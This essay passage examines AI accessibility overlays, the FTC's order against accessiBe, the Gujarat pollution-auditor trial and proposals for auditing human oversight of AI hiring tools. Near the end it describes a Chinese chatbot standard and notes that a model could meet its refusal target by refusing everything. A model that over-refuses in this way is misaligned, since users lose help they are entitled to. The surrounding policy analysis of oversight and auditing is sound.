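A website's owner installs an overlay by pasting a line of code into the site. Each visitor's browser then downloads the vendor's script, which usually adds a button that opens a toolbar for changing text size, colours and spacing. The script usually also looks for faults, such as an unlabelled button, and tries to repair them in the browser while the page loads. The website's own code doesn't change, so the faults return if the owner removes the script or it fails to load.

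According to the FTC, accessiBe's overlay did not repair PDFs, audio or video unless the customer bought extra services, and it had no effect on other companies' websites. A blind diner might read a restaurant's menu and then find that the booking page, which belongs to another company, does not work with a screen reader.

The toolbar can also duplicate tools that disabled people already have, and do the job worse. Carleton University in Canada decided against buying an overlay after looking into one whose built-in reader spoke at 264 words a minute, when many screen reader users listen at 800 or more.

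### The case against accessiBe

AccessiBe, founded in Israel in 2018, charged most of its customers $490 a year for an overlay called accessWidget. It advertised that its toolbar met 30 per cent of WCAG's requirements immediately and that its AI would meet the other 70 per cent within 48 hours. It said the software would then rescan the website every 24 hours to keep it compliant.

The FTC manually tested websites that used accessWidget and found failures in banking, medicine, property, restaurants and other industries. A screen reader announced a five-star rating as a "previous" button. On one menu, the dessert tab read as selected while the page showed appetisers. Some customers could not choose a mortgage term or a garment size. AccessiBe's own testers had found errors on nearly all the websites they checked by hand.

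The FTC also alleged that accessiBe had bought favourable articles and passed them off as independent. The company paid the blog Webdesigner Depot $1,900 for a review and approved the text before publication, and it paid another website $850. In some cases accessiBe asked publishers to leave out the word "sponsored", and it hired a marketing company to push criticism down Google's search results. A small business comparing products might therefore have read several reviews and learned only what accessiBe wanted it to know. False reviews do particular damage in this kind of market because buyers cannot see the quality of the product and have few other ways to judge it.

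AccessiBe settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued on 21 April 2025, required it to pay $1 million, which the FTC could use for refunds. AccessiBe can still sell the overlay, but for 20 years it may not claim that its automated products can make any website compliant or keep it compliant unless it has competent and reliable evidence. It also may not present paid reviews as independent opinions, and it must tell customers before they pay that the product does not repair other companies' websites.

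The payment equalled about a week of accessiBe's sales, based on the reported 2024 revenue of $51.3 million cited in Adrian Roselli's *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe*. Roselli, who has campaigned against overlays for years, calls the sum "a pittance". The restrictions on advertising may matter more, since each breach can cost accessiBe up to $51,744, according to the FTC.

The case also changes accessiBe's reasons for testing its product. Its internal tests became evidence against it, and a cautious employer might fear the same result from testing its hiring managers with planted errors. But under the order, accessiBe needs good evidence before it can make a claim about performance, so without tests it can advertise much less. It must also keep any tests that contradict its advertising.

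The FTC did not say what share of accessiBe's customers had faulty websites, referring in its complaint to "a number of instances". No court has ruled on the complaint. Still, the FTC examined whether accessiBe's product worked, which went further than its case against the privacy certifier TRUSTe, where it counted skipped checks.

### Who raised the alarm

The FTC acted after complaints from the public. One came from Haben Girma, a deafblind lawyer and author, according to the Law Office of Lainey Feingold's *Beware of AI Accessibility Promises* (2025). Feingold has represented blind people in technology disputes since 1995. In July 2021, the National Federation of the Blind had passed a resolution against accessiBe's claims, according to its president Mark Riccobono's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission Regarding the accessiBe Consent Order* (2025). More than 900 accessibility professionals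 signed a public statement criticising overlays, according to AFixt's *Overlays' false claims finally get their due*.

Some critics had a commercial interest in the case. AFixt sells accessibility work by skilled developers, and two of accessiBe's rivals, UsableNet and Accessible Web, wrote to the FTC in support of its case, as the agency's replies show (FTC, 2025). Their interest does not make them wrong, and outsiders could check their claims against WCAG. Even so, nearly four years passed between the National Federation of the Blind's resolution and the FTC's final order, and accessiBe kept growing for much of that time.

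### What blind users reported

Makati, Tigwell and Shinohara surveyed 47 blind and low-vision people and interviewed 12 of them for *The Promise and Pitfalls of Web Accessibility Overlays* (2024). Of the 34 who rated overlay features, 16 found them "not at all effective", eight "not very effective", seven "somewhat effective" and three "very effective". Twenty of the 47 said they had abandoned websites or visited them less because of overlays. Half reported that an overlay's screen reader had clashed with theirs, for example by talking over it or taking over its keyboard shortcuts.

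CREATE's *Accessibility overlays can make websites less accessible* (2024), a summary by one of the study's authors, reports that some participants did benefit from simple adjustments to text size or contrast. One interviewee said that disabled people were not the vendors' customers and that vendors were "selling fear of lawsuits".

These are people's recollections, not measurements of how long they took to buy something with and without an overlay. Makati and colleagues recruited partly through the National Federation of the Blind, which had already condemned accessiBe, and the interviewees knew more about technology than most people. Websites with overlays may also have been worse to begin with, so users may blame the overlay for some of the website's own faults.

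For her master's thesis, which she describes in the talk *Accessibility Overlays through a Scientific Lens*, Daniela Kubesch avoided that last problem by adding several overlays to copies of the same music festival website. The site broke 26 WCAG criteria. The automatic repairs fixed two of these, but one overlay also broke two that the site had met, which left its total at 26. That overlay had turned bold sentences into headings, which screen reader users rely on to navigate a page. Kubesch left the toolbars off for this test, so the result covers only the overlays' automatic changes.

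She then asked 21 people with permanent visual impairments to use the websites. More than a third never noticed an overlay. Those people rated the websites' usability highest, and the more a person engaged with the overlay, the lower the ratings were. The overlays may have caused the lower ratings, or people who were already struggling may have been more likely to turn to the overlays for help.

Yet seven of the 21 wanted to use overlays in future, six of them alongside their existing tools. The seventh wanted one on every website but had not noticed any during the study. Kubesch suggests that volunteers tend to be positive about new technology and that people badly want the access that overlays promise. Surveys of satisfied users, or of hiring managers who like their review screen, could therefore be misleading.

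### Tests with planted faults

*Evaluating AI-Powered Website Accessibility Overlays* (Hartman and Gorichanaz, 2025) is the closest parallel to a planted-error test for human reviewers. The researchers built two websites with known faults, installed three overlays on them, and tested the results with scanning software and by hand. The scans showed an improvement, but the researchers still found major barriers when they used a keyboard and a screen reader.

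In *Future Imperfect?*, a fuller version published in June 2026, Hartman and Gorichanaz report that the overlays corrected some moderate faults, such as missing alt text and unlabelled form fields. Many severe faults remained, even when an overlay rated the page "100% compliant". This is an example of the multitask problem, because the overlays did best on faults that are easy to detect, and an owner who judged them by a scan would have overestimated how much they helped.

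Alison Walden and Matt Vitale, two accessibility specialists, examined overlays that American state governments were using on their websites. According to their account in the Law Office of Lainey Feingold's *Why Accessibility Overlays Don't Work* (2026), the overlays did not solve the existing problems, and some made text harder to read or stopped parts of the website from working. When they looked again a year later, they found fewer states using overlays.

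### What lawsuit counts can show

Overlay vendors sold protection from lawsuits, so their critics often count the customers who were sued anyway. More than 1,000 companies with an overlay or similar widget faced an accessibility lawsuit in 2024, and 119 did in May 2025 alone, according to figures Feingold cites from UsableNet, which competes with overlay vendors. *Why Accessibility Overlays Don't Work (And What to Do Instead)*, from accessibleweb-guide, repeats another UsableNet figure, that 22.6 per cent of lawsuits concern websites with an overlay.

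That share looks high, because few websites use overlays. In 2022 data reported in a summary of Kubesch's (2025) *The Impact of Web Accessibility Overlays*, no more than 1.3 per cent of the websites in any group used one. But the comparison does not prove that overlays attract lawsuits. American online shops are often sued and are also likely to buy overlays, and some owners install one because they have already received a letter threatening legal action. Nobody knows how many lawsuits overlays have prevented, but the counts show that websites with overlays still get sued.

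Even the total number of lawsuits varies by source. *ADA Website Accessibility* (Corbeels, 2026) gives 3,117 federal website lawsuits in 2025. AudioEye, which sells accessibility software, counted 26,253 accessibility lawsuits that year, according to *European Accessibility Act 2026* (Satish M, 2026). The larger figure may include state cases or cases unrelated to websites, but AudioEye also has a reason to prefer a number that alarms potential customers.

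A small group of people brings most of these cases. Accessibility.com reviewed 92 of the 160 federal lawsuits in October 2026 for its *October 2026 website accessibility lawsuit report* (2026). Repeat plaintiffs brought 97 per cent of the cases it reviewed, and one law firm filed 34 per cent. The most frequent plaintiff had 117 earlier cases. Businesses may well regard these lawsuits as an industry. They are also a form of inspection that costs the government little. This inspection exists because anyone with a screen reader can test a website without the owner's permission.

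### The vendors' case

Price is the vendors' best argument. AccessiBe's comparison page listed professional accessibility services at up to $60,000 a year. A florist with a 20-page website will not pay that. If the alternative is to do nothing, an overlay that labels the order form and improves the contrast could help some customers. UsableNet, which competes with overlays, concedes that they can work for simple websites that only provide information.

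One small vendor, replying to a critic on the software marketplace AppSumo, says its fixes improve what a screen reader reads instead of overriding it. Some products do seem to do this for alt text and form labels, but a partial repair does not make a website compliant. AccessiBe could have truthfully advertised a cheap product that fixed some faults, but it promised compliance, presumably because frightened customers would pay more for that.

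Other vendors, such as AudioEye, combine automatic fixes with testing by experts. Digital Matters' *What Is AudioEye?* (2026) reports that the company has recurring revenue of $42.3 million a year from about 129,000 customers, which averages roughly $328 each. If an expert cost $100 an hour, that would buy about three hours a year, with nothing left for the software. Large customers probably pay far more and get far more attention. Customers who pay little should still ask how much human work is included, and an employer could ask the same of a vendor that promises a "human in the loop".

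AI may also help more if disabled people control it. *From Struggle to Success* (2026) describes AskEase, an assistant that guides screen reader users through a program step by step without changing the program's interface. Its customers would be the people who need access, and they would notice if it failed.

### After the order

The order binds only accessiBe, and the overlay market has survived it. The market's record gives some support both to Edelman's theory and to Bamberger and Mulligan's more hopeful account. Professionals identified the problem early, the FTC eventually agreed, and some state governments have dropped the product. But AudioEye's customer numbers suggest that small businesses still want a cheap, automatic fix. Some buyers have filed class actions against accessiBe and another overlay vendor, UserWay.

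The U.S. Department of Justice has given state and local governments more time to meet its web accessibility rule. The deadlines are now in 2027 and 2028, starting in April 2027.

Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required many businesses, including online shops, to make their digital services accessible. Seventeen months later, Satish M found warning letters, court cases and checks by national authorities, but no published fines. Deque's *From reactive litigation to proactive digital accessibility compliance* reports that two disability associations in France have sued four grocery retailers over websites that blind people could not use to buy food. Deque, which sells accessibility testing, expects the ongoing case to become a landmark. The defendants are the retailers, so the case may do little to clarify their software suppliers' obligations.

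### Who could expose a bad review

A blind customer who gets stuck in a keyboard trap on a website knows that something is wrong, and an expert can open the same page and name the accessibility criterion it fails. A rejected job candidate cannot see the human review of the AI's output, so other people would have to report problems with it.

Hiring managers are one possible source of evidence, since they know whether they had time to read the applications and what happened the last time they overrode the tool. A regulator could interview them in private, and a union could survey them. But they have jobs to protect, and they cannot report the errors they missed.

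Rejected candidates could learn more by pooling their evidence. The Workday plaintiff's rejection at 1:50 in the morning was a single clue. If a campaign group collected the times of 300 rejections and most had arrived within a minute of one another, the employer would struggle to claim that a manager had considered each one. Candidates in Europe could add the explanations that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling entitles them to request. Pooling would expose a missing review more easily than a careless one, and an employer could defeat it by delaying its emails.

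Researchers and rival vendors could repeat Hartman and Gorichanaz's experiment with a hiring tool. They would load it with invented applications, plant wrong scores, and ask experienced recruiters to review the applications on different companies' screens. No employer would have to take part. A vendor might refuse to sell to them, or its licence might forbid them to publish the results. If a rival vendor ran the test, someone else would need to check its choice of errors.

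A consumer protection agency could challenge the advertising, as the FTC did with accessiBe. If a vendor promises "effective human oversight", the agency could ask for evidence that people using the product catch errors. That would be a fair use of the accessiBe precedent, but a vendor could avoid the challenge by promising only a complete record of every approval, which it can provide even if the managers approve everything.

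None of these outsiders can see how one employer's managers perform on an ordinary working day. Someone has to go in and test the managers, and unless a regulator does it, the employer will probably choose and pay the tester.

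## Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they check

An employer that pays an auditor to test its hiring managers can choose a different auditor next year. To keep the work, the auditor may go easy on the managers or read their training certificates instead of testing them. To find out how much this arrangement distorts audits, someone has to repeat the auditor's measurements without warning the auditor. Four economists did this with factory pollution in western India.

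### A market for clean reports

The state of Gujarat has required yearly audits of many heavily polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The High Court set up the scheme with several safeguards. Audit teams needed degrees in relevant sciences and had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

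The plants hired and paid the auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. At the lower price, many auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them.

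The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year trial with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They chose about half the plants at random and changed the rules for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
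- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

The other plants stayed under the old rules. Late in the second year, the colleges repeated readings at some of these plants too, without warning their auditors. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of readings for airborne particles were over the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were.

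| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---:|---:|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just below the limit, according to repeat visits | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent but did not end them. Auditors still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

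Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings varied). A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of that difference, and limiting the influence of the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mainly from water pollution and from the worst polluters, while the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator used its powers. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 per cent of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent when it was less than one and a half times the limit. Plants seem to have reduced their pollution only if an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty.

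### Why the auditors became more honest

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Higher fees alone would probably have done little. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking proper measurements added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. An auditor who expected no repeat visits would usually have made more by keeping the extra fee and inventing the readings.

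In the second year of the trial, fifteen audit firms worked under both sets of rules. They reported more violations at plants under the new rules than under the old ones, so the trial did not simply attract more honest people.

The evidence on two of the changes is weaker. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. Auditors working under the old rules also became more accurate after one of their plants had received a repeat visit. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could explain the results. But the package needed the repeat readings, because the researchers could not have calculated the bonus without them.

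### Applying the trial to human oversight

The auditors in Gujarat misreported a number, but audits of human oversight often don't involve one. An honest auditor with a checklist could pass an employer whose managers miss nearly every error, and another auditor who read the same file would agree. Assigning auditors at random and paying them a fixed fee could therefore make such an audit more honest without making it more useful.

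To copy the trial properly, the auditor would have to plant known errors in the managers' queue and report the share they caught. Someone else would then repeat the test at a fifth of the employers, with fresh errors of similar difficulty. Chance would make individual comparisons unreliable. If managers really catch 80 per cent of errors and each test uses 50, the margin of error for the difference between two honest tests is

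1.96 × √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) = 0.16

or 16 percentage points either way. One repeat test could expose an auditor who reported 80 per cent when the true figure was 40, but not one who added ten points to please a client. Averaged over ten employers, the margin falls to about five points, so an auditor who regularly added ten would probably be found out. The Gujarat bonus also depended on averages over many readings.

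The planted errors should also arrive without notice. Auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could turn on its filters for the day. A hiring manager who knew it was audit week might likewise read every application.

The regulator would also have to act on the results. Article 14 of the AI Act sets no minimum error detection rate, so an employer could truthfully report that its managers catch 20 per cent of errors and face no obvious penalty. Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries, and that the effect could fade after two years if the people repeating the measurements began colluding with the auditors.

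### When the software seller brings the auditor

Many software audits concern security. SOC 2 is a security audit standard for service providers such as cloud software companies, according to Promise Legal's *SOC 2 Compliance Roadmap for Startups (2025)*. An accountancy firm examines the provider's controls and writes a report, which the provider shows to customers who want proof that their data is safe.

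A compliance automation firm may supply the policy templates, collect the evidence and introduce the auditor. Thoropass also audits the customers who use its software, through its own accountancy practice, according to YesPress's company profile *Thoropass*. The company assigns an auditor on the first day and covers more than 30 frameworks, including ISO/IEC 42001 for AI.

Having one company collect the evidence and audit it can save customers a lot of trouble. In the older process, according to the profile, a separately hired auditor often arrived at the end and rejected half the evidence. But an auditor is supposed to reject poor evidence, and one who works for the company that collected it has a reason to be less strict. That does not show that Thoropass's audits are lenient, and other accountants review its practice. For human oversight, though, one company could write the control "a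 reviewer is assigned", collect the reviewer's name and confirm that the control is in place, without anyone outside the company asking whether naming a reviewer was enough.

A dispute over another firm shows how hard these reports are to judge from outside. In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a compliance automation start-up, of fabricating evidence for security certifications and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, treats these claims as unproven. According to *The Delve Scandal*, from the newsletter Inc., Delve disputes the claims and says its reports resemble one another because they use standard industry templates. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the commentator Oliver says he has not verified the allegations but argues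 that SOC 2 had already become a box-ticking exercise.

Delve's explanation is plausible, since companies that start from the same template will end up with similar reports. But if even careful audits produce near-identical reports, a customer cannot tell from the wording whether anyone tested anything. IANS warns that if certifications are flawed, the companies that relied on them may be liable. Californian retailers and publishers similarly learned that they could be liable for relying on flawed cookie software.

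### Auditors assigned by a regulator

The proposals for better audits differ mainly in who controls the auditor.

| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The regulator, on paper |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, which repeated a fifth of the readings |
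| Licensed private regulators | The company, from a licensed list | The company | The government, by measuring results |
| Illinois law | The AI developer | The AI developer | The state can read a redacted report |
| UK plan | Usually the company | Usually the company | Professional and accreditation bodies |

The most direct remedy is to make the Gujarat trial permanent and extend it to AI. A regulator could charge a fee to every employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool and use the money to send auditors it chooses. Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of their reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, though they call the figures "far from definitive".

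The best objection to assigning auditors is that an assigned auditor has to learn a business the company's regular auditor already knows. Duflo and colleagues accept this for complicated work such as financial audits and suggest longer assignments, but those would also give the auditor time to get friendly with the client. The problem is smaller for a test with planted errors, because the tester needs the job description, some realistic applications and access to the queue, but not detailed knowledge of the employer's accounts.

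Politics may be a bigger obstacle. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission spoke in favour of making public companies change auditors regularly, but this did not become law. When Duflo and colleagues published their study, they knew of no market where anyone other than the audited company hired the auditor.

A regulator that assigned auditors could require them to measure how well human reviewers catch AI errors, or could give them a checklist. If it chose the checklist, the auditors would be more independent but would still review the same documents.

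### Private regulators that compete

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose giving outside auditors more power. Under their plan, the government decides what result it wants, such as hiring without unjustified discrimination, and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each company must pay one of them to regulate it. That regulator writes rules, monitors the company and, if the government allows it, can impose fines.

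Companies may switch regulators, so the regulators compete on price and convenience. The government measures the results and can suspend or withdraw their licences, which is supposed to stop them from competing by being lenient. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will attract investors and engineers who can invent better tests than a government department would. The government would also have perhaps five or ten regulators to watch instead of 1,000 companies. Clark works for Anthropic, an AI developer that such a scheme might regulate.

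Gujarat's old system is a warning because it already had competing private auditors who could lose their licences, and that threat had little effect while the regulator was not repeating their measurements. Hadfield and Clark give two more warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator had too little money to supervise Boeing's work properly. Hadfield and Clark accept that their plan would fail in the same way if governments did not pay for oversight, and that governments would still need their own technical experts.

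This plan could still lead to real tests of human review, because it starts with required results. A government could require private regulators to show that reviewers in the companies they supervise catch a given share of planted errors. If it required only "effective oversight", the regulators would have to define the term themselves, and those with the cheapest acceptable definition would probably win customers.

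Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard that sets numbers of this kind for chatbots. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The second limit is needed because a model could meet the first by refusing everything. A test of hiring managers also needs both kinds of limit. Hadfield and Clark say the Chinese standard's effect on quality and cost is unknown.

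### Illinois's annual audit

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers of frontier AI models to hire an independent auditor every year. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit requirement as the law's most significant difference from its counterparts in California and New York.

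The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a nuclear weapon, so it does not apply to an employer's review of job candidates. Under its definition, a catastrophic risk can involve a model that carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be a serious crime if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight". The law does not define that phrase.

The developer picks and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's findings. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier model safety. It can see unredacted documents. Its report must explain its methods, say whether the developer has substantially complied, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

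These rules prevent a developer from paying extra for a good report, but the developer can still hire a different auditor after a bad one. The audit provisions don't limit how many years an auditor may serve or require anyone to repeat its work. Very few developers may be large enough to be covered, so losing one client could cost a specialist auditor much of its income. Hadfield and Clark see a similar problem with their own plan, because two or three companies cannot support a competitive market of regulators.

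The strongest argument for Illinois's approach is that auditors will see material that outsiders usually cannot, and will have to tell readers how they examined it, including whether they only read policies.

The developer will largely determine whether anyone tests error detection. Each developer has to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the auditor checks whether it did. If the developer promises regular tests with planted failures for the staff who monitor a model, the auditor can ask for the results, but if it promises only that staff will monitor the model, the auditor can ask for their names and a log. The FTC could catch TRUSTe because TRUSTe had promised a specific number of checks, so a cautious developer may prefer a vaguer promise.

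The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI safety is a new subject for auditors, so the first audit firms and their clients will probably have a large influence on what counts as best practice. Lauren Edelman described how employers and their advisers gained the same kind of influence over discrimination law.

### The UK's plan for a profession

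The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wants to improve the auditors that check AI systems for other companies. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) sets out three ways to raise quality, as listed by the blogger wildandempty in *Auditing AI Without Illusions*: credentials for individuals, certification of their methods, and accreditation of their firms. The roadmap does not propose regulating AI products.

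Work on the plan has begun. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* reports that BCS, a professional body for computing, leads on professional standards, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute lead on innovation and measurement. BCS describes a code of ethics and a register of practitioners in *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance*. These would help an honest employer that does not know whom to hire, because at present a consultant who has never tested a reviewer can offer the same service as an experienced one.

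The best objection again comes from Gujarat, where auditors had degrees and certificates and were barred from serving the same plant for too long, yet still misreported 29 per cent of readings. Better qualifications do not remove an auditor's wish to be hired again. A professional body can expel members who cheat, but it first has to catch them, and a code of ethics does not provide a second set of measurements to check theirs against.

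The plan could lead to either kind of audit. If the bodies that certify methods insist on planted errors and the measurement specialists develop good sets of them, an employer could buy a sound test from any accredited firm. But *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that questions remain about what good AI assurance should look like. UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, is developing accreditation for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. A company could earn that certificate without anyone measuring how many errors its reviewers catch.

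Other businesses may influence what evidence auditors provide. techUK says investors already ask for assurance evidence and insurers consider it when deciding on cover. A customer that only needs something for its files may accept a certificate. An insurer that must pay when a wrongly rejected candidate sues has more reason to ask for the error detection rate, but only if such candidates can find out what happened and win their cases.
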